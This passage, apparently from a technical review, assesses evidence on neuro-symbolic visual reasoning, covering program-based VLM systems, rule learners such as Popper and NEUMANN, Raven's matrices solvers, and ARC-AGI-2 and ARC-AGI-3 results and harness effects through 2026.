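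*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* comes closer to separating them by using one small VLM, InternVL1.5-2B, both alone and inside VisProg. The researchers trained each version on GQA and tested it on GQA and on questions about photographs from another collection, Open Images.

| | GQA: before training | After | Open Images: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
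| VLM alone | 63.2 | 64.6 | 41.0 | 42.7 |
| Same VLM inside VisProg | 56.3 | 58.0 | 40.6 | 44.7 |

On GQA, the VLM scored about seven points lower when used within a program than on its own, even though the program version also had a detector and the language model DeepSeek-V3. A newer detector and a newer VLM didn't help, and VisProg scored 56.2% before training. In a manual check of 100 examples per test, most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. In Gupta and Kembhavi's check three years earlier, wrong programs were the most common cause of errors on GQA.

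The program did help with transfer. After training on GQA, the program version led by two points on Open Images. The VLM that the researchers had fine-tuned on its own scored 43.5% when they put it inside VisProg. Running the program therefore accounts for 0.8 points of the lead, and training the VLM through the program accounts for the other 1.2. The researchers suggest that smaller tasks vary less between collections. For example, "What is the person wearing?", asked about a cropped figure, is much the same question in both. The explanation is plausible, but a two-point lead on one pair of tests is weak evidence for a general claim.

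In *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), larger VLMs beat older program-based systems on the paper's own questions about sets of objects, such as which noodles on a shelf have the most calories. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 38.6%, while ViperGPT scored 34.5% and VisProg 25.8%, both with programs written by GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues' own system, which uses a VLM with only 7 billion weights to write programs in a small language of set operations, scored 93.8%.

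That gap is weak evidence for the value of programs, because Cheng and colleagues trained their program writer on up to 80,000 examples with correct programs but only prompted the end-to-end models. To check whether the gap came from access to nutritional facts, they gave those models the same table their own system could consult, but this raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B only to 42.1%. Training the 7-billion-weight VLM to answer the same questions directly would have been a fairer test, but they didn't do this.

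More than half of the benchmark's images are computer-generated, which is another reason for caution. A second test supposedly uses questions chosen from GQA, but the example given is a counting question (how many red things are left of a small sphere), and Zhu and colleagues note that GQA has no counting questions.

None of these studies tests a leading 2026 VLM on photographs, with or without a program, so they can't show whether explicit programs still help when the VLM is much stronger.

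### Two systems from late 2025

*Concept-RuleNet* and RUNE, a satellite-image search system, both use explicit rules with pretrained models. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) classifies images with rules that a language model writes. A VLM first describes sample training images of each class. GPT-4o-mini turns these descriptions into possible signs of the class and combines up to three signs into a rule. One rule for farmland requires rows of crops and green areas that indicate active farming.

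At test time, a VLM estimates the probability that each sign is present. A rule's score is the lowest probability among its signs, and a class's score is that of its highest-scoring rule. The system then takes a weighted average of the class's score and the VLM's direct prediction, using weights that the researchers tuned for each dataset. In one example, the VLM alone gave the correct type of blood cell a probability of 0.48, and the highest-scoring rule gave it 0.95. With equal weights, the combined score is about 0.72.

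The results below are for LLaVA-1.6, the newest general VLM in the study. Symbol-LLM is an earlier method that generates rules from the class names without using any images.

| Images | VLM alone | With Symbol-LLM | With Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 10.1 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| Skin conditions | 36.7 | 38.2 | 48.7 |
| Satellite land use (UC Merced) | 38.7 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Satellite land use (WHU) | 27.3 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
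| Plants and animals | 61.3 | 61.3 | 63.5 |

The comparison with Symbol-LLM supports the claim that rules work better when they are written using information from real images. It doesn't show that rules beat an equally strong end-to-end model. Concept-RuleNet used labelled training images and a second language model, while the VLM alone had neither, and Sinha and colleagues did not fine-tune any end-to-end model on the same images. The blood-cell scores are also too low for practical use. Random guessing among the eight cell types would be right 12.5% of the time, and even an extended version of the system reached only 21.4%.

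The choice of component could matter as much as the rules. When Sinha and colleagues used a medical VLM to check for the signs, accuracy on skin conditions rose from 48.7% to 66.3% with LLaVA-1.6 but fell with the two other general VLMs. On blood cells, accuracy fell with all three. These results contradict their conclusion that a medical checker improves performance on both medical datasets.

RUNE, presented in *Neurosymbolic Inference on Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Text-to-Image Retrieval* (Mezzi, Burghouts and Kruithof, 2025), finds satellite and aerial images that match a description. GPT-4o translates the description into logic, and a detector, YOLO11, finds the objects. The logic combines the detector's confidence scores. For "a plane to the left of another plane", two planes detected with confidence 0.90 and 0.85 give a score of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 if one is left of the other,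 and 0 otherwise. The image receives the highest score of any pair.

If a description involves ten objects and the image has 100 detections, there are 100¹⁰ ways to assign detections to objects. RUNE avoids most of them by evaluating unconnected parts of the description separately and considering only objects of the right type. In one example with seven objects, this leaves 1,066 combinations.

For the simplest descriptions, RUNE's top result was always correct. The top result was correct 80% of the time for the best version of OpenCLIP, a general model that matches pictures to text, and 63% of the time for RemoteCLIP, a similar model trained on satellite images. Of the first ten results, 78% were correct for RUNE, 56% for OpenCLIP and 61% for RemoteCLIP. From the simplest descriptions to the most complex, precision fell by about 5% for both RUNE and the best version of RemoteCLIP, and by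 far more for most other models. When objects were harder to detect, precision fell by 15% for RUNE and 8% for RemoteCLIP.

Mezzi and colleagues' test also suits their system, RUNE. They built it from DOTA, a collection of labelled aerial images, and their detector was trained on DOTA too. The descriptions use the same object types and relations as RUNE's logic, such as "aligned" and "isolated", so the system had a suitable vocabulary from the start, as NS-VQA did on CLEVR. They compared RUNE with CLIP-type models and versions of LLaVA. GPT-4o can also process images, but they used it only as RUNE's translator, so the study lacks a comparison with an equally strong end-to-end model.

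### Evidence from use

None of the studies above measured a system in everyday use. The medical images in Concept-RuleNet and the dashcam photographs in BDD-OIA both come from benchmarks. A test under working conditions would have to count missed cases and false alarms on new images and compare them with those of the existing procedure.

Mezzi and colleagues tested RUNE on photographs that a drone took after a flood. The task was to find flooded buildings, and a building counted as flooded if it touched a flooded road. Nine of RUNE's first ten results were correct. But there were only 20 photographs, and half of them showed flooded buildings, so a random order would get about five of the first ten right. Mezzi and colleagues also supplied the true outlines of the buildings and flooded roads, so the experiment tested the rule but not perception.

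Some projects are still in development. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (November 2026) announces a system to inspect welds for a Pennsylvania manufacturer and a second case study on General Motors assembly lines. A neural network will look for defects in pictures of welds, such as cracks and porosity (small holes). The system will then use a knowledge graph, a set of linked facts and engineering rules, to suggest a cause, such as moving the electrode too fast, and a person will decide whether to change the setting. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for either case study, but the partners plan to measure energy use in the workshops before and after introducing the tools.

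## Puzzle benchmarks and competitions in which the rule must be found

Rule induction puzzles give a system only a few solved examples, so it has to find the rule before it can apply it to a new case, whereas a question about a photograph specifies what to work out. The puzzles test coverage most directly, because a system that can't express the hidden rule fails even when it reads every picture correctly.

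### Finding a rule from detected facts

Suppose a concept extractor has listed the objects in four small pictures, and a person has sorted the pictures into two groups.

| Picture | Objects | In the group? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red cube, blue sphere | yes |
| 2 | red cube, green cone | yes |
| 3 | red sphere, blue cube | no |
| 4 | green cube, blue cone | no |

A rule learner builds candidate rules from the words in the list, starting with the shortest. The rule "some object is red" fails because it accepts picture 3 as well as pictures 1 and 2. "Some object is a cube" accepts all four pictures, "some object is a sphere" rejects picture 2, and the other one-word rules fail too. The learner then tries two-word rules and keeps "some object is both red and a cube", which accepts pictures 1 and 2 and rejects the others.

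When a rule fails, the learner can skip some related rules without testing them, which shortens the search. Since "a sphere" misses picture 2, the stricter rule "a blue sphere" must miss it too. Since "something red" wrongly accepts picture 3, the looser rule "something red or green" must also accept it. Popper, a program that Cropper and Morel published in 2020, prunes its candidates this way. It belongs to inductive logic programming, the branch of AI that learns logical rules from examples.

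Longer rules also fit the four pictures, such as "a red cube together with something that isn't red". The learner prefers the shorter rule, but the examples don't show that it is the intended one. A picture with two red cubes and nothing else would distinguish the two rules.

Perception errors can lead the learner to a wrong rule. If the extractor labels the red cube in picture 2 as orange, the rule "a red cube" no longer fits. The learner may instead choose "something orange or a blue sphere", which fits the mistaken list but has nothing to do with the real grouping.

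### Giving candidate rules adjustable weights

Popper treats each fact as true or false and either keeps or drops each rule. NEUMANN, the system presented in *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues, 2024), instead gives each fact the extractor's probability and each candidate rule a weight.

NEUMANN stores the rules as a graph in which some nodes represent facts and others represent the conditions of a rule. A condition node multiplies the values of its facts. If an object is red with probability 0.9 and a cube with probability 0.8, the value for "red and a cube" is 0.72. The node passes this value, scaled by the rule's weight, to the fact that the rule concludes. When several rules support the same conclusion, a smooth version of the maximum combines their values. Repeating these steps lets the conclusion of one rule serve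 as a condition of another.

Every step is arithmetic, so an error in the final classification produces a gradient for every rule's weight. In the four-picture example, more weight on "something red" helps with pictures 1 and 2 but hurts with picture 3. More weight on "a red cube" helps with the first two and does no harm elsewhere, so training increases that weight. People still have to supply the vocabulary and the limits on the form of the rules, and training can only choose among rules that fit them.

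Shindo and colleagues also used NEUMANN on problems about scenes for which it has no picture. The system learns an operation, such as deleting an object, from examples, then answers a question about how the scene would look after that operation.

Another option is to start with a pretrained extractor. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BLIP, a VLM, on a few labelled images so that it could name concepts such as the suit and rank of a playing card. A separate learner then found the rules from labels for the whole task, such as which player wins a round. Reasoning shortcuts are less likely because the concepts are learned from pretraining and image labels instead of from the final answers.

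### How accurate the facts must be

*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) measures how well an extractor must perform for a rule learner to succeed. The extractor divides the picture into slots, as DeepObjectLog does, and learns mostly by reconstructing it. Labels for each object's shape, colour, size, material and position, given for a small share of the training images, tie separate parts of the internal representation to named concepts. The system keeps the most likely value of each concept and passes these values as facts to Popper or another rule learner.

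When trained with labels for 1% of CLEVR's 70,000 training images, the extractor identified 71% of shapes correctly but only 22% of colours. Popper still found the rule "contains a yellow sphere". It needed labels for about 25% of the images, when colour accuracy was 82%, to find "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", and for 75%, or 52,500 images, to find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube". Tiwari and colleagues emphasise that labels for 1% of the images can be enough, which is true only for the simplest rules.

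They also compared four learners, all using an extractor trained with 15% of the labels. The fourth is an adapted version of the Concept Learner. The table gives F1 scores.

| Rule to find | Popper | Decision tree | Bayesian network | Concept Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large red sphere | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| A blue sphere and a yellow cube | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A green metal cylinder or a yellow rubber cube | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
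| Exactly two metal objects | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| All spheres are blue | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The extractor misread about a fifth of the colours, so even the correct rule would put some pictures in the wrong group. Popper's perfect scores therefore presumably mean that it found the right rule, not that the whole system classified every picture correctly.

Popper's two zeros have a different cause. It also scored zero when given the true facts, so better perception would not have helped. In this setup, Popper could not find a rule that counts objects or applies to all of them.

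New kinds of images also caused problems. An extractor trained on CLEVR and then fine-tuned on a version with textured surfaces recognised 91% of shapes but only 22% of colours. When transferred from textured to plain objects, it reached about 90% on all concepts.

Tiwari and colleagues also trained the extractor on one collection of skin photographs and tested it on another, using it to tell malignant from benign lesions. With 1% of the labels, it classified 74.7% of cases correctly, compared with 69.5% for DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. On the original collection, DINOv2 scored 81.5% and the extractor 65.7%. DINOv2 also did better on the new collection when more labels were available.

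One rule for the skin photographs combined a diagnosis, melanoma, with a place on the body, the back. The learners found this rule almost perfectly when given true facts, but scored near zero with most of the extractors. No version of Tiwari and colleagues' own extractor identified the body part correctly more than 46% of the time. The best result, about 0.9, came from a network that represents the whole picture without dividing it into objects. Dividing the picture probably doesn't help to find a tumour's place on the body, because that place isn't a property of a separate object in the photograph.

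### Raven's matrices

Raven's progressive matrices are a standard intelligence test. The last panel of a three-by-three grid is missing, and the test-taker chooses it from several options. RAVEN, a computer-generated version, gives eight options. Its panels have five attributes: the number and position of the objects, and their type, size and colour. Along the rows, each attribute follows one of four kinds of rule: it stays constant, changes by a fixed step, has a third value found by adding or subtracting the first two, or takes the same three values in an order that varies between rows.

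*Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduces PrAE, a system for these puzzles. A network estimates the probability of each attribute value in each panel. An inference layer then calculates how well each rule explains the first two rows, applies the rules to the third row to predict the missing panel, and picks the option closest to that prediction.

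Suppose the first row has panels with 1, 2 and 3 objects, and the second has 2, 3 and either 4 (probability 0.9) or 5 (probability 0.1). "Add one each time" fits both rows if the uncertain panel has 4 objects. "The first two add up to the third" fits both if that panel has 5. No other rule fits, so these two get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the third row starts with 3 and 4, the missing panel has 5 objects with probability 0.9 and 7 with probability 0.1.

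*A Neuro-Vector-Symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2023) presents NVSA, which does a similar calculation with long vectors. It encodes numbers so that multiplying the vectors for 2 and 3 element by element gives the vector for 5. NVSA can then test an addition rule with a few vector operations instead of checking every combination of values. Hersche and colleagues report that this made the reasoning about a hundred times faster.

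Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by training PrAE on panels with a two-by-two grid of places and testing it on all seven of RAVEN's layouts. On I-RAVEN, a version with better wrong options, PrAE scored 85% on the familiar layout and 96% to 97% on panels with one object in each half. It scored only 46% on three-by-three grids, which have more and smaller objects, and averaged 77% overall. NVSA averaged 88.1% on I-RAVEN, but that figure doesn't measure transfer from a single layout.

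I-RAVEN was made to fix a flaw in the original test, whose generator made the wrong options by changing the right one. A network could therefore often pick the right answer by finding the option that had most in common with the others, without looking at the matrix.

PrAE and NVSA both have the attributes, their possible values and all four kinds of rule built in. The systems work out which of these rules governs each attribute, which is much easier than discovering a rule. The transfer results therefore show that the built-in rules work across layouts, as they were designed to, and that perception carries over to some layouts better than to others. Learn-VRF, a follow-up system from Hersche's group, learns the form of the rules from data, though it builds them from vector operations that its designers supplied. It can handle some pairings of rule and attribute that were missing from training.

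### ARC-AGI and its coded grids

The rules of the ARC-AGI puzzles cannot be listed in advance. François Chollet introduced the first set in 2019, and ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. As Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair from before a change and one from after it. The solver must find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, but all the rules use ideas that almost everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 usually combine two or more rules, and people spend a median of 2.3 minutes on an attempt.

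In a simple case, a blue outline encloses some empty cells in the "before" grid, and those cells are yellow in the "after" grid. A red cell elsewhere stays the same. The solver then gets a new grid with a blue outline of another size and shape, and must produce the whole "after" grid with every cell correct.

People see these puzzles as coloured grids, but a program can receive each grid as a table of numbers from 0 to 9, with 2 for red. The program doesn't have to recognise red under different lighting or infer the hidden part of a chair, which removes much of the perception problem, including the part that caused most errors on photographs.

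The solver still has to decide which cells belong together. A common method treats all touching non-background cells as one object, so it merges a red bar with any blue square the bar touches. If the rule moves only the bar, this grouping is wrong even though the colour of every cell is correct.

### Object lists, hand-made patterns and pure search

In *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explicit list of objects helps a language model with ARC-AGI-2. Ordinary code finds the objects and records their positions, colours and enclosed holes. A language model then looks for matches among 22 patterns, such as "fill the enclosed cells". The system repeats this search five times, keeps patterns that recur across the examples, and passes the best three to Grok-4 as a hint. Grok-4 usually writes the final grid itself, so most answers don't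 come from running an explicit rule.

On the public ARC-AGI-2 set, with two attempts allowed per puzzle, Grok-4 alone scored 16.0% and the full system 24.4%. Part of that difference came from having Grok-4 solve each puzzle several times and taking a vote on each cell. Das and colleagues separated the two effects:

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| One direct answer | 15.0 |
| Voting, no hints | 17.5 |
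| Hints, no voting | 20.5 |
| Hints and voting | 24.4 |

Hints added 5.5 points without voting and 6.9 points with voting. On a set of 120 puzzles, 6.9 points is about eight puzzles. Two other language models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, also helped to prepare the hints, so the gain reflects extra models as well as explicit structure.

Das and colleagues' score rose to 30.8% when they combined their system with ARC Lang Solver. In ARC Lang Solver, a language model writes rules in plain English, tests them on the examples and revises them, without a list of objects or fixed patterns. It scored 26.6% alone, slightly more than the system with explicit objects. The two evidently solve somewhat different puzzles, but the comparison is not evidence that explicit objects are the better approach overall.

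People designed the 22 patterns after studying 100 training puzzles. When Das and colleagues applied the same method to KiVA, a test of visual analogies, they needed a new set of patterns. With the new patterns, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 51.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 76.0% to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Case and Danger's system, AlexNot, uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It keeps a population of programs, varies them and favours those that best compress the examples, balancing a program's length against the errors in its output. It uses hand-written pattern detectors to identify promising changes. This applies the same preference for simple rules to ones that fit the examples imperfectly.

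AlexNot, which has no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Such a system can compete here only because the grids are supplied as symbols, and it could not work from photographs.

AlexNot combined with NVARC, a purely neural solver, scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of the 2026 competition. That competition uses different puzzles, so the two scores can't show how much the network added. Case and Danger argue that the combination is better than either part, and the result shows that a symbolic search that takes little compute can run within the same time limit as a large network.

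### Results up to December 2026

ARC-AGI-2 has a public set and two hidden sets. The organisers use the semi-private set to test commercial models, which run on their owners' servers. They keep the private set for the final ranking of competition entries, which run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a 2026 goal of 85% on the private set, within fixed compute limits.

NVARC won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with 24.03% on the private set. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the top three entries improved mainly through ensembles and test-time training, in which a network trains further on each puzzle's examples before answering. NVARC also trained on many artificial puzzles.

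A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private set, and three other teams passed 85%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also gives the score. Neither report states whether Chen's system writes programs.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents based on an open language model that scored 87.22% on the competition's leaderboard. Several agents independently write and test programs for the hidden rule, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the resulting grids. Land's (2026) solver searches through text, images and code at once, then has a model compare all the lines of reasoning before choosing an answer. The solver scored 72.9% on the semi-private set.

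Networks can also do fairly well without writing programs. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) draws each grid on a canvas and trains a vision network to turn one image into another. With test-time training, the network solved 60.4% of the puzzles in the older ARC-AGI-1 without explicit rules or a language model.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small games. At each step, the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colour codes and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

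In June 2026, the leading competition entry was The Duck, by Tufa Labs. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, The Duck turns the game state into Python variables, then writes and runs code to choose its moves. The second and third entries choose actions directly from the board, without writing code. Tufa Labs later won the final ranking with 72.56%. Frieder's system, whose agents test guesses about the rules with short runs of actions and save useful scripts, scored 75.56% on the leaderboard during the competition.

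Commercial models improved even faster. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same set with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions.

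ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the difference. The standard harness lets the model keep the notes it chooses. The other one, a "provider adapter", also preserves its internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Both definitions concern memory, and neither includes a tool for running code. Faisal gives the latest scores in both set-ups:

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
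|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The next table shows how the main systems reach their answers. Only scores on the same test are comparable.

| Test | System | Score (%) | Program search or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, public set | AlexNot | 13.33 | Program search, no network |
| ARC-AGI-2, public set | Das and colleagues, hints and voting | 24.4 | Fixed patterns, mostly as hints |
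| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Land | 72.9 | Code, text and images |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 leaderboard | AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53 | Program search beside a network |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 leaderboard | Frieder | 87.22 | Writes and tests programs |
| ARC-AGI-2, private set | NVARC, 2025 | 24.03 | Neither |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | GPT-6 Astra, standard | 62.7 | Not part of the harness |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set | GPT-6 Astra, adapter | 99.9 | Not part of the harness |
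| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 leaderboard | Frieder | 75.56 | Tests guesses, reuses scripts |

### Whether models that write code are hybrids

Supporters of neuro-symbolic AI can claim many of these results as examples of their approach. When Frieder's agents solve a puzzle, a network proposes a rule as a program, an interpreter applies it exactly, and a mismatch with the examples shows that the rule is wrong. Popper uses the same cycle of proposing and testing. The main difference is that a language model proposes far better candidates than a search through short rules, and can write them in a language that can express far more.

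The clearest evidence for this reading comes from Zeng and colleagues. Their harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against the moves so far, and use the program to plan. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it, using the same weights.

That gain could have other causes. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Schema also changes how the model keeps track of what it has seen, and memory alone can raise scores substantially. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 to retaining its reasoning and condensing long histories.

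The opposing reading is that the network deserves the credit. The semi-private score rose from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September with a new model. Tufa Labs, whose system does run code, attributed its progress to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-made tools made the model worse. AlexNot has the exact execution without the network, and its score is low. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard, more than AlexNot and NVARC achieved together.

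GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit neatly into either reading. ARC Prize observed that it described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. Nobody designed those symbols or gave the model a rule language. Fodor and Pylyshyn had conceded that a network could implement a symbol system, and they would recognise this as an example. For an engineer, it means that a trained network can produce its own explicit rules when a problem requires them.

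The 99.9% score depends on both the model and the surrounding software. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes it to the software, but the provider adapter contains no knowledge of the games and preserves the model's own reasoning. The score is therefore little evidence about whether explicit rules help.

Part of the dispute is over what "neuro-symbolic" means. Code-writing agents qualify if the term covers any system in which a network's output passes through exact rules. Most of them don't qualify under a narrower definition, in which people choose the concepts and keep perception separate from inference, because the model chooses the concepts itself and can look at the grid again at any time. ARC-AGI is weak evidence about perception under either definition, since its grids are already encoded as symbols.

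To measure how much a model gains from running code, researchers would have to give one strong model the same puzzles, memory and computing budget, with and without an interpreter. The experiment by Das and colleagues has a similar design, but it tests hints instead of code, on a model from 2025. Frieder concludes that top results come from many design and training choices, with no single decisive component.

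### What hidden puzzles guard against

Hidden puzzles prevent a system from succeeding by recalling published answers. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out for their own scores, because ARC-AGI-2's public set was online before some of their models came out. Hidden puzzles also stop people from designing patterns to fit the test. The developer of the third-placed ARC-AGI-3 entry in June found that results on the public games were a poor predictor of leaderboard results.

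Leaderboard scores can mislead even when the puzzles are secret, because the best of many attempts is likely to be partly lucky. In 2026, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two competitions. If a system's true success rate is 87%, its score on 120 puzzles will typically differ from that by about three points through chance. Using a separate private set for the final ranking reduces this problem.

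The hidden sets use the same grids and basic ideas as the public set that developers practise on, and teams can generate any number of similar puzzles for training, as the NVARC team did. A high score therefore shows that a system can find new rules of a familiar sort, but not that it would find the rule behind a set of X-rays, where someone first has to decide which features to name.

A correct grid also doesn't prove that the system found the intended rule. In the four-picture example, "a red cube" and "a red cube and something that isn't red" give different answers only for pictures in which every object is red, and a puzzle with one or two test grids may never include such a case. Researchers can read a program and run it on more grids to check which rule it follows, but a network that outputs only a grid gives them no rule to inspect. The winning competition systems are open source and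 run offline, so other researchers can also switch off code execution in those that use it and measure how far the score falls.
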